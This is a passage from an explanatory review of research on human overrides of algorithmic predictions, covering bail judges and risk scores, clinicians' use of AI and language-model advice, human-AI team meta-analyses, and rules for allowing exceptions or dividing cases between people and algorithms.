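In the mid-Atlantic city, 90% of judges did worse than their algorithm, while the judge in Dane County did better than the PSA on several measures. Both results can be right, because the Dane County analysis covers only one judge, and finding one who beats an algorithm isn't surprising if about a tenth of judges do.

The two studies also used different cutoffs. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm set to release the same share of defendants, while Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's own recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions.

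Suppose, for example, that a judge and a risk score rank 100 defendants in the same order, but the judge requires cash bail for the riskiest 25 and the score recommends it for the riskiest 36. Of the 11 defendants for whom the two differ, 3 would be arrested again if released without bail and 8 would not. The score therefore makes 3 fewer false negatives than the judge but 8 more false positives, or 5 more errors overall. Comparing them at the same rate of cash bail would show no difference.

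The difference in cutoffs probably explains much of the disagreement, since the Dane County judge's clearest advantage was in false positives. The county's data are public, so a researcher could test this by raising the PSA's cutoff until it recommended cash bail in about 25% of cases.

The studies also measured losses differently. Because the release rate was fixed, Angelova and colleagues needed to count only misconduct among released defendants. They treated defendants who paid bail and went home as released. In the Dane County study, cash bail counted as a false positive if the defendant would have avoided misconduct without it, even if he paid it the same day.

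The algorithms also differed. The PSA seems to have predicted weakly in Dane County, and a weak score is easier for judges to outperform. The mid-Atlantic result also depends on extrapolating from lenient judges, because bounds alone were consistent with almost any result. Ben-Michael and colleagues got informative bounds in Dane County partly because the judge rarely demanded cash from people the PSA would have released.

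### Public defenders who didn't use a prediction

Judges in both trials received the PSA with the case. *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) found that lawyers may not use a prediction when they have to choose to look at it. The researchers gave public defenders software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. The defenders had said they were very interested, but they used the software so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentences.

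In the researchers' tests, which included a prediction quiz, the software predicted sentences better than the defenders did. In interviews, the defenders said they were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the software would help much. Some distrusted it because it lacked information they had about the case. Such information can justify adjusting a prediction, as with Professor Glotz's broken leg, but it is a poor reason to ignore software that is usually more accurate than the defender.

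Some also had ethical concerns about how to design such an algorithm. Abrams and colleagues report that these concerns reduced trust and use. One difficult choice would be whether to include a client's race. If judges sentence Black defendants more harshly, a prediction that leaves out race may be too optimistic for a Black client, but one that includes it may persuade that client to accept a worse plea deal.

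Judges in Pennsylvania were also unenthusiastic about a sentencing tool, according to interviews described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. After years of pressure from activists, lawyers and academics, the state's sentencing commission had stopped the tool from showing judges the risk scores. It only encouraged them to order more information, typically a presentence report, about low-risk and high-risk defendants. Judges commonly said it wasn't particularly helpful, and none of those interviewed wanted to change how they ordered reports. They had much less to gain from their tool than the public defenders did, since it no longer gave them a prediction.

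## Experiments on how clinicians combine predictions with their own knowledge

The court trials showed how a score changed judges' decisions, but not how judges weighed it against what they already knew, because nobody asked them for their own estimates of the risk. In experiments with clinicians, researchers can ask a doctor to estimate how likely a disease is, show her a prediction, and ask her to estimate again. If the researchers know how reliable the prediction is, they can calculate what her second estimate should have been.

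### Radiologists with and without AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists always saw the X-ray and, depending on the case, also saw an AI's prediction, the patient's history, both, or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the chance of several conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

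The AI was CheXpert, an academic program from 2019 trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It used only the image, so only the radiologists could use the patient's history. Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy and saw its predictions for 50 example patients.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each radiologist's estimate with the verdict of five experienced chest specialists who had both the X-ray and the history. A condition counted as present if the specialists' average estimate was above 50%. A radiologist who gave a 30% chance to a condition that counted as present was 70 percentage points off. The average error was 22 points. The specialists could be wrong, but the results were similar when the researchers kept only the cases with a clear verdict.

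The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at distinguishing patients with a condition from patients without it, as measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 50%. The AI's AUC was about 85%, and the best possible combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have reached 88%.

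Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, or about 1 percentage point. Seeing the AI's prediction made no clear difference on average, although the radiologists did take it into account. When they could see it, their estimates were 18% closer to the AI's and they spent 4% longer on each case. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy didn't significantly change the results.

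Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it put the chance of a condition below 20%, but made both their estimates and their decisions worse when the prediction was uncertain. Predictions also helped radiologists who would have been unsure on their own, but hurt the performance of those who would have been confident that the condition was absent.

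A clinician who combines evidence correctly would not show this pattern. A prediction can mislead her about one patient, but seeing it shouldn't make her less accurate on average across many patients with the same AI score.

### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, is easiest to apply with odds. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more common that evidence is among people with the condition than among people without it.

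Suppose a radiologist sees a hazy patch on an X-ray and puts the chance of a condition at 50%. An AI then gives the X-ray a middling score. In this invented example, 50 of every 100 patients whose X-rays look like this to her have the condition. The AI gives a middling score to 10 of those 50 and to 20 of the 50 without the condition. So 10 of the 30 patients with this kind of patch and a middling score have the condition, and her estimate should fall to 33%. The score is half as common among patients with the condition as among those without it, so she should multiply her odds by 0.5.

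A clinician might see that a score is reassuring but hardly change her mind, because she gives it too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

She might also forget that she and the AI are looking at the same X-ray. Most patients without the condition have clear X-rays and get scores near zero, so across the whole hospital, a middling score is twice as common among patients with the condition as among those without it. If she treats the score as independent evidence, she doubles her odds and ends up at 67%. But the score is above zero because of the patch, which she has already taken into account. Among patients who have such a patch, a middling score makes the condition less likely.

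The researchers describe both mistakes with one equation:

$$\log O_{\text{after}} = b \log L + d \log O_{\text{before}}$$

Here $O$ is the radiologist's odds before and after she sees the AI's score, and $L$ is the factor by which the score should multiply them. A radiologist who updates correctly has $b = d = 1$ and calculates $L$ from patients who look the same to her. Agarwal and colleagues estimated $b$ at 0.26 and $d$ at 0.88. They also found that the equation fitted the radiologists' answers best when $L$ was calculated from all patients, as if the AI's score were independent evidence.

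Applied to the example, the estimate of 0.26 gives these results ($d$ makes no difference because her own odds are 1 to 1):

| How she uses the AI's score | Her odds are multiplied by | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.5 | 33% |
| Gives it too little weight | 0.84 | 46% |
| Treats it as independent evidence | 2 | 67% |
| Makes both mistakes | 1.2 | 54% |

A radiologist whose only error is giving the AI's score too little weight still adjusts her estimate in the right direction and does better than she would without the AI. But if she treats the score as independent of her own information, she can adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. In the experiment, when the AI gave a condition a 20% to 60% chance, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them.

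Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the radiologists' assessments by how the estimate would change if the radiologist treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information. In 22.5% of assessments, the estimate would move in the wrong direction, and the AI's prediction increased the average error by about 4 points. In another 25%, it would move in the right direction without going too far, and the prediction reduced the error by nearly 10 points. In the remaining half, it would move in the right direction but might go too far, and the prediction increased the error by about 3 points.

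The evidence that radiologists misused the predictions is stronger than the evidence about how they misused them. To work out how radiologists should have updated their estimates, the researchers had to assume that a radiologist's reported estimates reflect everything in the image that both she and the AI detected. They also hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance. But radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI's score was close to zero, which doesn't fit an obvious alternative explanation, that fear of missing a disease made them willing to revise only upwards.

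With the AI, 48% of the radiologists improved. Neither their experience nor their accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would improve. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 reanalysis by Daniel Martin, who found larger gains among radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy. This makes sense, because doctors need to know how reliable their own judgment is to decide how much weight to give a prediction.

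### The same test result under two labels

The radiologists may have given the AI too little weight because it was an AI. Psychologists call a reluctance to use algorithms "algorithm aversion". The term comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey about people who avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. But people also tend to stick to their own opinions whatever the new evidence is. To separate these explanations, researchers need to show doctors the same evidence from two sources.

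*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) studied this with 372 family doctors from more than a fifth of Denmark's clinics. Each doctor read descriptions of six patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each one, the doctor estimated the chance of a bacterial infection, saw a positive or negative test result, and estimated again. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the doctors that the result came from a urine dipstick, and the other half that it came from an AI that used the patient's medical records. They told both groups that the test detects 80% of infections and is negative for 60% of patients without one.

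Doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18 percentage points after a dipstick result and 11 points after an AI result, which is 41% less. They didn't seem to think the dipstick was more accurate than the researchers had told them, since their own earlier guesses were slightly lower than the stated figures.

Much of the difference came from doctors who almost completely ignored the AI. About 34% of the doctors in the AI group changed their estimates by less than 3 points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. When asked what they had considered, these doctors tended to mention distrust of the tool or not knowing how it worked. Doctors who used it were more likely to mention that it drew on more data than they had. The doctors who ignored it worked in clinics that made less use of email and video consultations, but their antibiotic prescribing wasn't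 noticeably worse than that of the others.

Even the doctors who used the AI gave too little weight to its negative results. With these accuracy figures, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative one divides them by three, so the negative result is more informative. A doctor who starts at 50% should go up to 67% after a positive result or down to 25% after a negative one. The researchers' estimates imply that the average doctor would go to about 68% or 23% in the dipstick group, and to about 65% or 35% in the AI group. Danish doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick of this kind helps to rule out an infection. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors had no such rule for the AI, and that the accuracy figures alone didn't make up for its absence.

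This affected treatment too. Doctors who had planned to prescribe an antibiotic were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

The researchers also tested whether doctors count the same evidence twice. Each doctor saw three more cases, each with an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed. The researchers told some doctors that the AI had already used the dipstick result, which meant the dipstick added little or no new information, and told the rest that the two results were independent. If the doctors had updated correctly, the first group's estimates would have moved about 7 points less than the second group's, but both groups' estimates moved by almost the same amount. In similar low-risk cases, doctors prescribed nearly twice as many antibiotics when they saw a positive dipstick result beside a positive AI result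 that already included it.

This is more direct evidence of double counting than the radiology experiment, because the researchers controlled the overlap and reminded doctors of it on every screen. It also complicates the usual advice to make AI more transparent. More than three-quarters of the doctors wanted to see the dipstick result separately, but seeing it gives them a chance to count it again.

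### Physicians who kept trusting a wrong classification

Doctors can also give an AI far too much weight. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to decide whether to treat each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was worthless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physicians immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

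Participants gave the drug to 89% of the patients the AI labeled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. They then rated how well it worked from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, because the recovery rate was 50 percentage points higher with the drug than without it. The average ratings were 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

The physicians' own treatment choices may have made the AI's mistake harder to notice. At these rates, the average physician would treat 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and see 19 of the 30 recover. She would treat 17 of the other 30 and see about 14 recover. If she compared only the number of recoveries in each group, the AI would seem to be right, but the second group had fewer recoveries because she had treated fewer patients in it. To find the error, she had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered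 equally often in both groups.

In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, although the correct rating for both was zero.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians had some reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, and the instructions didn't say whether anyone had tested the AI. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons could justify the physicians' early decisions, but they are a weaker defence of the ratings they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments don't show that the physicians trusted the classification because it came from an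 AI, since nobody received the same classification from another source. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public made similar mistakes with a classification that wasn't explicitly linked to AI.

### Doctors working with language models

Language models such as ChatGPT can discuss a case instead of giving a single number, so a doctor has more to check and can be misled in more ways. In an early trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through difficult written cases. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, access hardly improved the doctors' scores, although GPT-4 alone did much better than the doctors.

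Doctors have gained more in later trials, but they still haven't clearly done better than the model alone:

| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 88% |

The percentages aren't comparable between rows, because Goh and colleagues scored the quality of reasoning and the other trials measured accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the model each gave an opinion, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. The clinicians' results did not differ significantly from the model's 90%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that in another trial, of 92 doctors making treatment decisions, GPT-4 raised scores by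 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the doctors with GPT-4 didn't outperform GPT-4 alone in that trial either.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, saw a model's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 110 times and did not adopt it 61 times. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 31 times and gave it up 17 times. They rejected correct advice about twice as often as incorrect advice, mainly because the model was right in most of the disagreements. If they had always followed the model, they would have answered 644 of the 736 questions correctly instead of 608.

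In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one randomly chosen group, which scored significantly lower than the group with error-free suggestions. The training evidently didn't make the physicians immune to automation bias, though the trial can't show whether it helped, because all of them had received it.

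The clearest cases of automation bias are those in which a doctor abandons a correct answer for wrong advice, since a doctor who follows wrong advice may otherwise never have known the right answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) counted these cases among medical experts who judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. Time pressure didn't make changes from right to wrong more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

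### Whether explanations help

An explanation should help a doctor notice when a model's reasoning is bad. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats for GPT-4's answers with 101 American radiologists and 20 real cases. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12 percentage points more often than those without GPT-4. Accuracy was 5 points higher with a diagnosis that had little or no explanation and 2.5 points higher with a list of five possible diagnoses, but both differences could be due to chance.

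When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same wrong diagnosis as its first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for the other two formats. This is surprising, because doctors use lists of alternatives to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. When every entry has a plausible justification, the first may look as if it has already been judged better than the others.

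Step-by-step reasoning may have helped partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it used it. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the first choice on its list. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer statistically significant. The benefit remained in another analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right.

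In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were more likely to follow the model's answer when they thought a cited source supported it, whether the answer was right or wrong. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time when they saw support for it and 34% of the time when they didn't. They resisted wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported it, compared with 23 of 25 when they didn't. The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so some physicians may have judged a source favourably because they already found the answer convincing. Still, checking whether a source supports an answer is a poor safeguard if the source is irrelevant to the patient or the physician misreads it.

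*AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a deliberately biased AI made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw visual explanations of its predictions.

### Why some doctors trust too little and others too much

The results of these experiments differ partly because each could detect different errors. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, the classification was always worthless, so physicians could go wrong by trusting it but not by ignoring it. A doctor who distrusts every algorithm would have done well there but badly in the radiology experiment, where the AI was more accurate than most of the participants. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues made both kinds of error, rejecting 36% of the correct advice that could have helped them and accepting 35% of the wrong advice that could have harmed them.

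Other differences are probably real. The radiologists had an X-ray in front of them and the Danish doctors knew the symptoms of a common infection, whereas the physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues had no knowledge of the disease. Doctors seem to defer more when they have little evidence of their own. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* fits this pattern. In this small study, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the AI's incorrect recommendations, even though they reported less trust in them on average. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on an AI that classified skin images, a task they knew well.

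*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. Instructions may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175 students playing clinicians, found that a warning made them less likely to pick up the AI's bias.

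It seems to make little difference whether clinicians see the AI's output before or after making their own assessment. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians did about equally well in either order. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues also got similar results in a version of the experiment where they always read the X-ray on their own before seeing the AI's output.

### What written cases leave out

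Most of these experiments use vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient. In many of the language-model trials, the doctor and the model read the same text, so the doctor can improve on the model only by reasoning better about the same facts. In a clinic, she also learns from questioning and examining the patient, which is apparently how the Danish doctors studied by Ribers and Ullrich matched an algorithm that had far more data. The model's advantage in vignettes therefore probably overstates its advantage over a doctor who has met the patient.

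Vignettes also leave out what happens after the first decision. In practice, a family doctor can ask the patient to call in two days, which makes a wrong first guess less harmful. She can also learn how far to trust a tool she uses every week. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study of lung scans in which radiologists who received feedback rejected the AI's information less often over time, although they never stopped rejecting it entirely. Feedback was not enough to correct the mistakes of the physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues, who saw every outcome immediately. Most doctors wait much longer to learn what happened, and often never find out.

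Doctors can't be sued over their decisions about imaginary patients. None of the Danish doctors mentioned liability when they explained how they had used the AI, but Denmark compensates injured patients without holding individual doctors responsible. In the United States, a doctor might follow an AI to protect herself from a lawsuit, or ignore it for fear of having to defend a decision she can't explain.

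Some evidence suggests that low stakes did not make participants careless. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the same X-rays for real patients. In Denmark, doctors who prescribed more antibiotics in the vignettes also tended to work in clinics that prescribed more for similar patients.

Some experiments have tested AI in conditions closer to real care. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a model that made suggestions while doctors questioned a simulated patient, and it also found signs of over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some real patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The specialists' notes about these patients were almost indistinguishable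 from their notes about the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the specialists didn't simply copy the chatbot's assessments, but the notes would also look the same if the specialists had ignored the chatbot.

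## Who should have the final say, and in which cases

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

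The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one of the pooled studies, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds with the help of an AI that was right 73% of the time. They judged 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. They identified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI.

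Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. A simpler reason may also be that people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, so a habit of sticking to their own opinion would have done more harm when that opinion was worse than the AI's.

Most participants also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told any participants the right answers as they went along. When the AI explained its advice, human–AI combinations did about 0.3 standard deviations better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, if participants got this feedback, and about 0.3 worse if they didn't. The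 first figure is very uncertain, and no study assigned feedback at random. Bail judges can't get full feedback anyway, because they never learn how the defendants they detained would have behaved if released.

### Reviews of medicine and the courts

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) reports that in a 2025 meta-analysis of 52 studies, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

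Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors go further in a 2026 *JAMA* essay, described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They argue that once an AI is reliably better than doctors at a task, doctors who check its work will probably make the results worse. Two of the four have business interests in medical AI, and most of their evidence comes from simulated patients. But they also cite a randomised trial in which real patients who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it.

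The essay compares medicine to chess, where by 2017 programs playing alone had surpassed the best human-program teams. But chess is a poor guide to overrides, because the program sees the whole board and the human therefore has no private information.

*Man and machine* finds that risk scores in the courts are often overridden and have at most modest effects. It cites an older meta-analysis of 22 studies that found 37% lower odds of incarceration with a risk tool. In a court that locked up half its defendants, that would be a sizable drop, from 50% to about 39%. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

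A hospital or court can't use these averages to decide which cases to leave to people, because most of the experiments compared accuracy across all cases and didn't separate out those in which the person had information the AI lacked. Strong, Rogers and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and mostly studied the interpretation of diagnostic tests.

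### What different override rules would do

Suppose a score's recommendations are right for 800 of 1,000 patients, and both kinds of error are equally bad. A doctor wants to override 160 of them. In 40 cases, her reason is that the patient takes a blood thinner, which the score leaves out, and she is right in 30. In the other 120 she has a hunch, and she is right in 44. Since either she or the score must be right, each good override adds one correct decision and each bad one removes one. (The numbers are invented.)

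| Rule | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Free overrides | 74 | 86 | 788 |
| Only for patients on blood thinners | 30 | 10 | 820 |
| At most 80, and she keeps her best | 52 | 28 | 824 |
| At most 80, and she can't tell which are best | 37 | 43 | 794 |

Banning overrides is best if every kind of override is wrong more often than right. This is most likely when the person has no information that the algorithm lacks, as with Cowgill's screeners, who read the same résumés as the algorithm. But a ban can move discretion to somebody else. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that sentencing guidelines, which were partly meant to make judges more consistent, may have shifted discretion to prosecutors, who choose the charges.

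Letting people override an algorithm freely works best when they are better than the algorithm overall, as in the bird experiment, or can tell which of their disagreements with it are well founded.

A list of permitted reasons for overriding the algorithm makes sense if the institution can name facts the algorithm lacks and verify them. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) gives a theoretical argument for keeping the list short. The theorem concerns fixed rules for combining two parties' probability estimates when nobody knows how their errors are related. Unless such a rule essentially always follows the same party, it will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two. The other party can safely step in only when the answer is obvious, as with Professor Glotz's broken leg.

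High confidence alone does not justify an override. A doctor may be right in 95 of the 100 cases where she is 95% sure, but if the algorithm disagrees with her only in the other five, all her overrides in those 100 cases will be wrong.

The mid-Atlantic bail study suggests that a list of reasons for overriding the score might include a violent charge involving an adult victim but not an out-of-state address, though the researchers didn't test such a list. If the court already records a useful fact, it could add that fact to the score so that judges no longer need to override because of it.

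A court could instead reserve discretion for judges whose past overrides have worked, but it would often choose the wrong judges. The mid-Atlantic judges seem to differ in skill, but the average judge there released about 500 defendants, so chance alone would typically move her failure rate up or down by about 1.6 percentage points.

### A budget for exceptions

A firm that caps exceptions must decide how many to allow and for whom. Frankel (2019), in *Selecting Applicants*, works this out for a firm whose hiring manager is well informed but biased.

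The firm must hire a fixed share of applicants and sees each one's test score. The manager also interviews them and learns more about their quality, $Q$. She cares about $Q + B$, where $B$ is her personal bias for or against the applicant. The firm can't check her impressions and doesn't tie her pay to results.

A hiring manager may like two applicants with the same score equally, even if one is excellent but dull and the other is mediocre but charming. No rule based on scores can make her tell them apart. But if her biases are just random personal tastes, the applicants she likes more are still better on average, so the firm should let her choose among people with the same score.

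A firm shouldn't let a hiring manager choose freely between applicants with different scores. Part of her enthusiasm is bias, so she would turn down too many high scorers for low scorers she likes. The firm can prevent this by fixing the share of applicants she hires at each score. The best shares are those at which the last person she hires at each score has the same expected quality. If her last hire among the low scorers were worse than her last hire among the high scorers, the firm would gain by moving a job from the low scorers to the high scorers.

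When quality, scores, impressions and biases all follow bell curves, the best share to hire at score $t$ is

$$\alpha(t) = \Phi(\gamma t - \gamma_0)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, and $\gamma_0$ sets how many people the firm hires overall. The steepness, $\gamma$, measures how closely the manager must follow the test. It should be higher if she is more biased or learns less from interviews, and lower if the test is less informative.

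The firm can get the same result by setting a minimum average score for the people she hires. If the minimum is 70, she can hire somebody who scored 50 if she also hires, for example, somebody who scored 90. Each such exception leaves less room for others. Under further conditions, this is also the best rule when the firm doesn't know how biased or well informed she is. In simulations with 12 to 96 applicants, Frankel found that the rule achieved a large share of the theoretical maximum.

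This is a theoretical result. None of the 15 firms in the hiring-test study imposed such a limit, so their managers' exception rates can't show what the limit should be. The result also depends on the manager's enthusiasm being at least a weak sign of quality. If she preferred worse applicants, the firm would do better to choose randomly among applicants with the same score.

A cap on overrides is also harder to justify for bail decisions than for hiring. If a judge used up her overrides on Monday, a defendant who appeared on Thursday with an equally strong case for release would have to stay in jail.

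### Dividing the cases

An institution can also let the algorithm decide some cases and people decide the rest. This works if the algorithm's score shows which cases the algorithm would decide better than people would. In the Danish antibiotics study, dividing the cases this way did better than leaving every decision to the algorithm.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method for finding the best division and tested it on fact-checking. Suppose an AI gives a statement a probability $x$ of being true. Somebody who simply followed the AI would be right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$, or 95% of the time if $x$ is 0.95. Let $V(x)$ be the share of such statements that people classify correctly after seeing $x$. The AI should decide alone wherever

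$$V(x) < \max(x, 1-x)$$

The same function shows whether to give people exact probabilities in the remaining cases. Suppose people get 66% right when the AI shows 50%, and 74% right when it shows 70%. If the two kinds of case are equally common, they get 70% right overall. The AI could instead show 60% for all of them. If people then got 68% right, exact probabilities would be better. If they got 72% right, perhaps because the vaguer number made them check more carefully, it would be better to be vague. (These numbers are invented.)

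In the experiment, online participants could search the web before judging each statement. The best policy was for the AI to decide when it was confident and for people to decide the rest after seeing the AI's exact probability. Hiding the probability in those remaining cases made almost no difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the work rather than from helping people with their share. The researchers used the first stage of the experiment to predict the accuracy of five policies, and all five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the second-stage results.

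People did worse than the AI in cases where it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. They gave the AI's probabilities about the right weight, unlike the radiologists who gave an AI's predictions too little weight.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer produced it. This assumption could fail when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence, such as one X-ray. To estimate $V(x)$, the designer also needs the right answers, which are easier to get for fact-checking than for bail.

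*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a similar proposal for radiology by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School. The AI would read the cases where its confidence is high. Clinicians would read the rest and see the AI's prediction only when they were unsure.

The best division also changes as AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. In the 2026 version of the paper, the researchers repeated their calculations with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy left a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people, and it was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

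If the law requires a person to make every decision, the fact-checking results support showing that person the AI's probability each time. A simpler three-level display, like a traffic light, did about as well. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, suggest showing the few most relevant facts about a case instead of a prediction, so that the person can combine them with what she already knows. In their simulation with housing data, simulated decision-makers made better estimates from ten well-chosen facts than from all 43. Nobody yet knows whether a judge or doctor would do as well.

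Human and AI judgments can also be combined without giving either the final say. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone. The people and the models made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out.

### Accountability and appeals

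An institution may have reasons to keep a person in charge even if the algorithm is more accurate. Someone who is detained can reasonably want to know why, to correct mistakes in their record, and to speak to somebody who can change the decision. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe concerns that secret formulas and impersonal decisions deny defendants due process. In interviews cited by Qian, clinicians regarded being able to understand and override an AI's recommendation as a non-negotiable safety feature.

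An algorithm's secrecy is a weak argument for overrides, because a court can publish the formula it uses, as the designers of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did. Judges' reasoning can also be hard to understand. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that well-regulated algorithms are easier to diagnose and fix than people.

A more serious objection is that a reviewer who doesn't catch errors gives false assurance. Dell'Acqua's recruiters stopped checking a good algorithm, and the Alabama hospital's staff dismissed nearly every allergy alert. If a firm tells a rejected applicant that a person approved the decision, he may not challenge it, and the firm may not look for faults in the algorithm. The reviewer may also take the blame for a mistake she had little chance of noticing.

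The case for accountability therefore supports a right of appeal more strongly than it supports unrestricted overrides. Somebody who appeals can bring new facts, so the reviewer is more likely to have information the algorithm lacked. But appeals catch only errors that people notice. A defendant knows he is in jail, while a patient wrongly sent home from hospital may not realise anything is wrong until she collapses.

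Institutions that rely on reviewers to catch such errors could test those reviewers by mixing recommendations known to be wrong into their ordinary work, with safeguards to stop anyone from acting on them. If reviewers miss most of these recommendations, their approval provides little protection.

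## What the override evidence implies for the economic value of human judgment

Some economists argue that human judgment becomes more valuable as machines lower the cost of prediction. If so, bail judges' judgment may not be worth less than people thought, even if most of them would predict better by following a formula.

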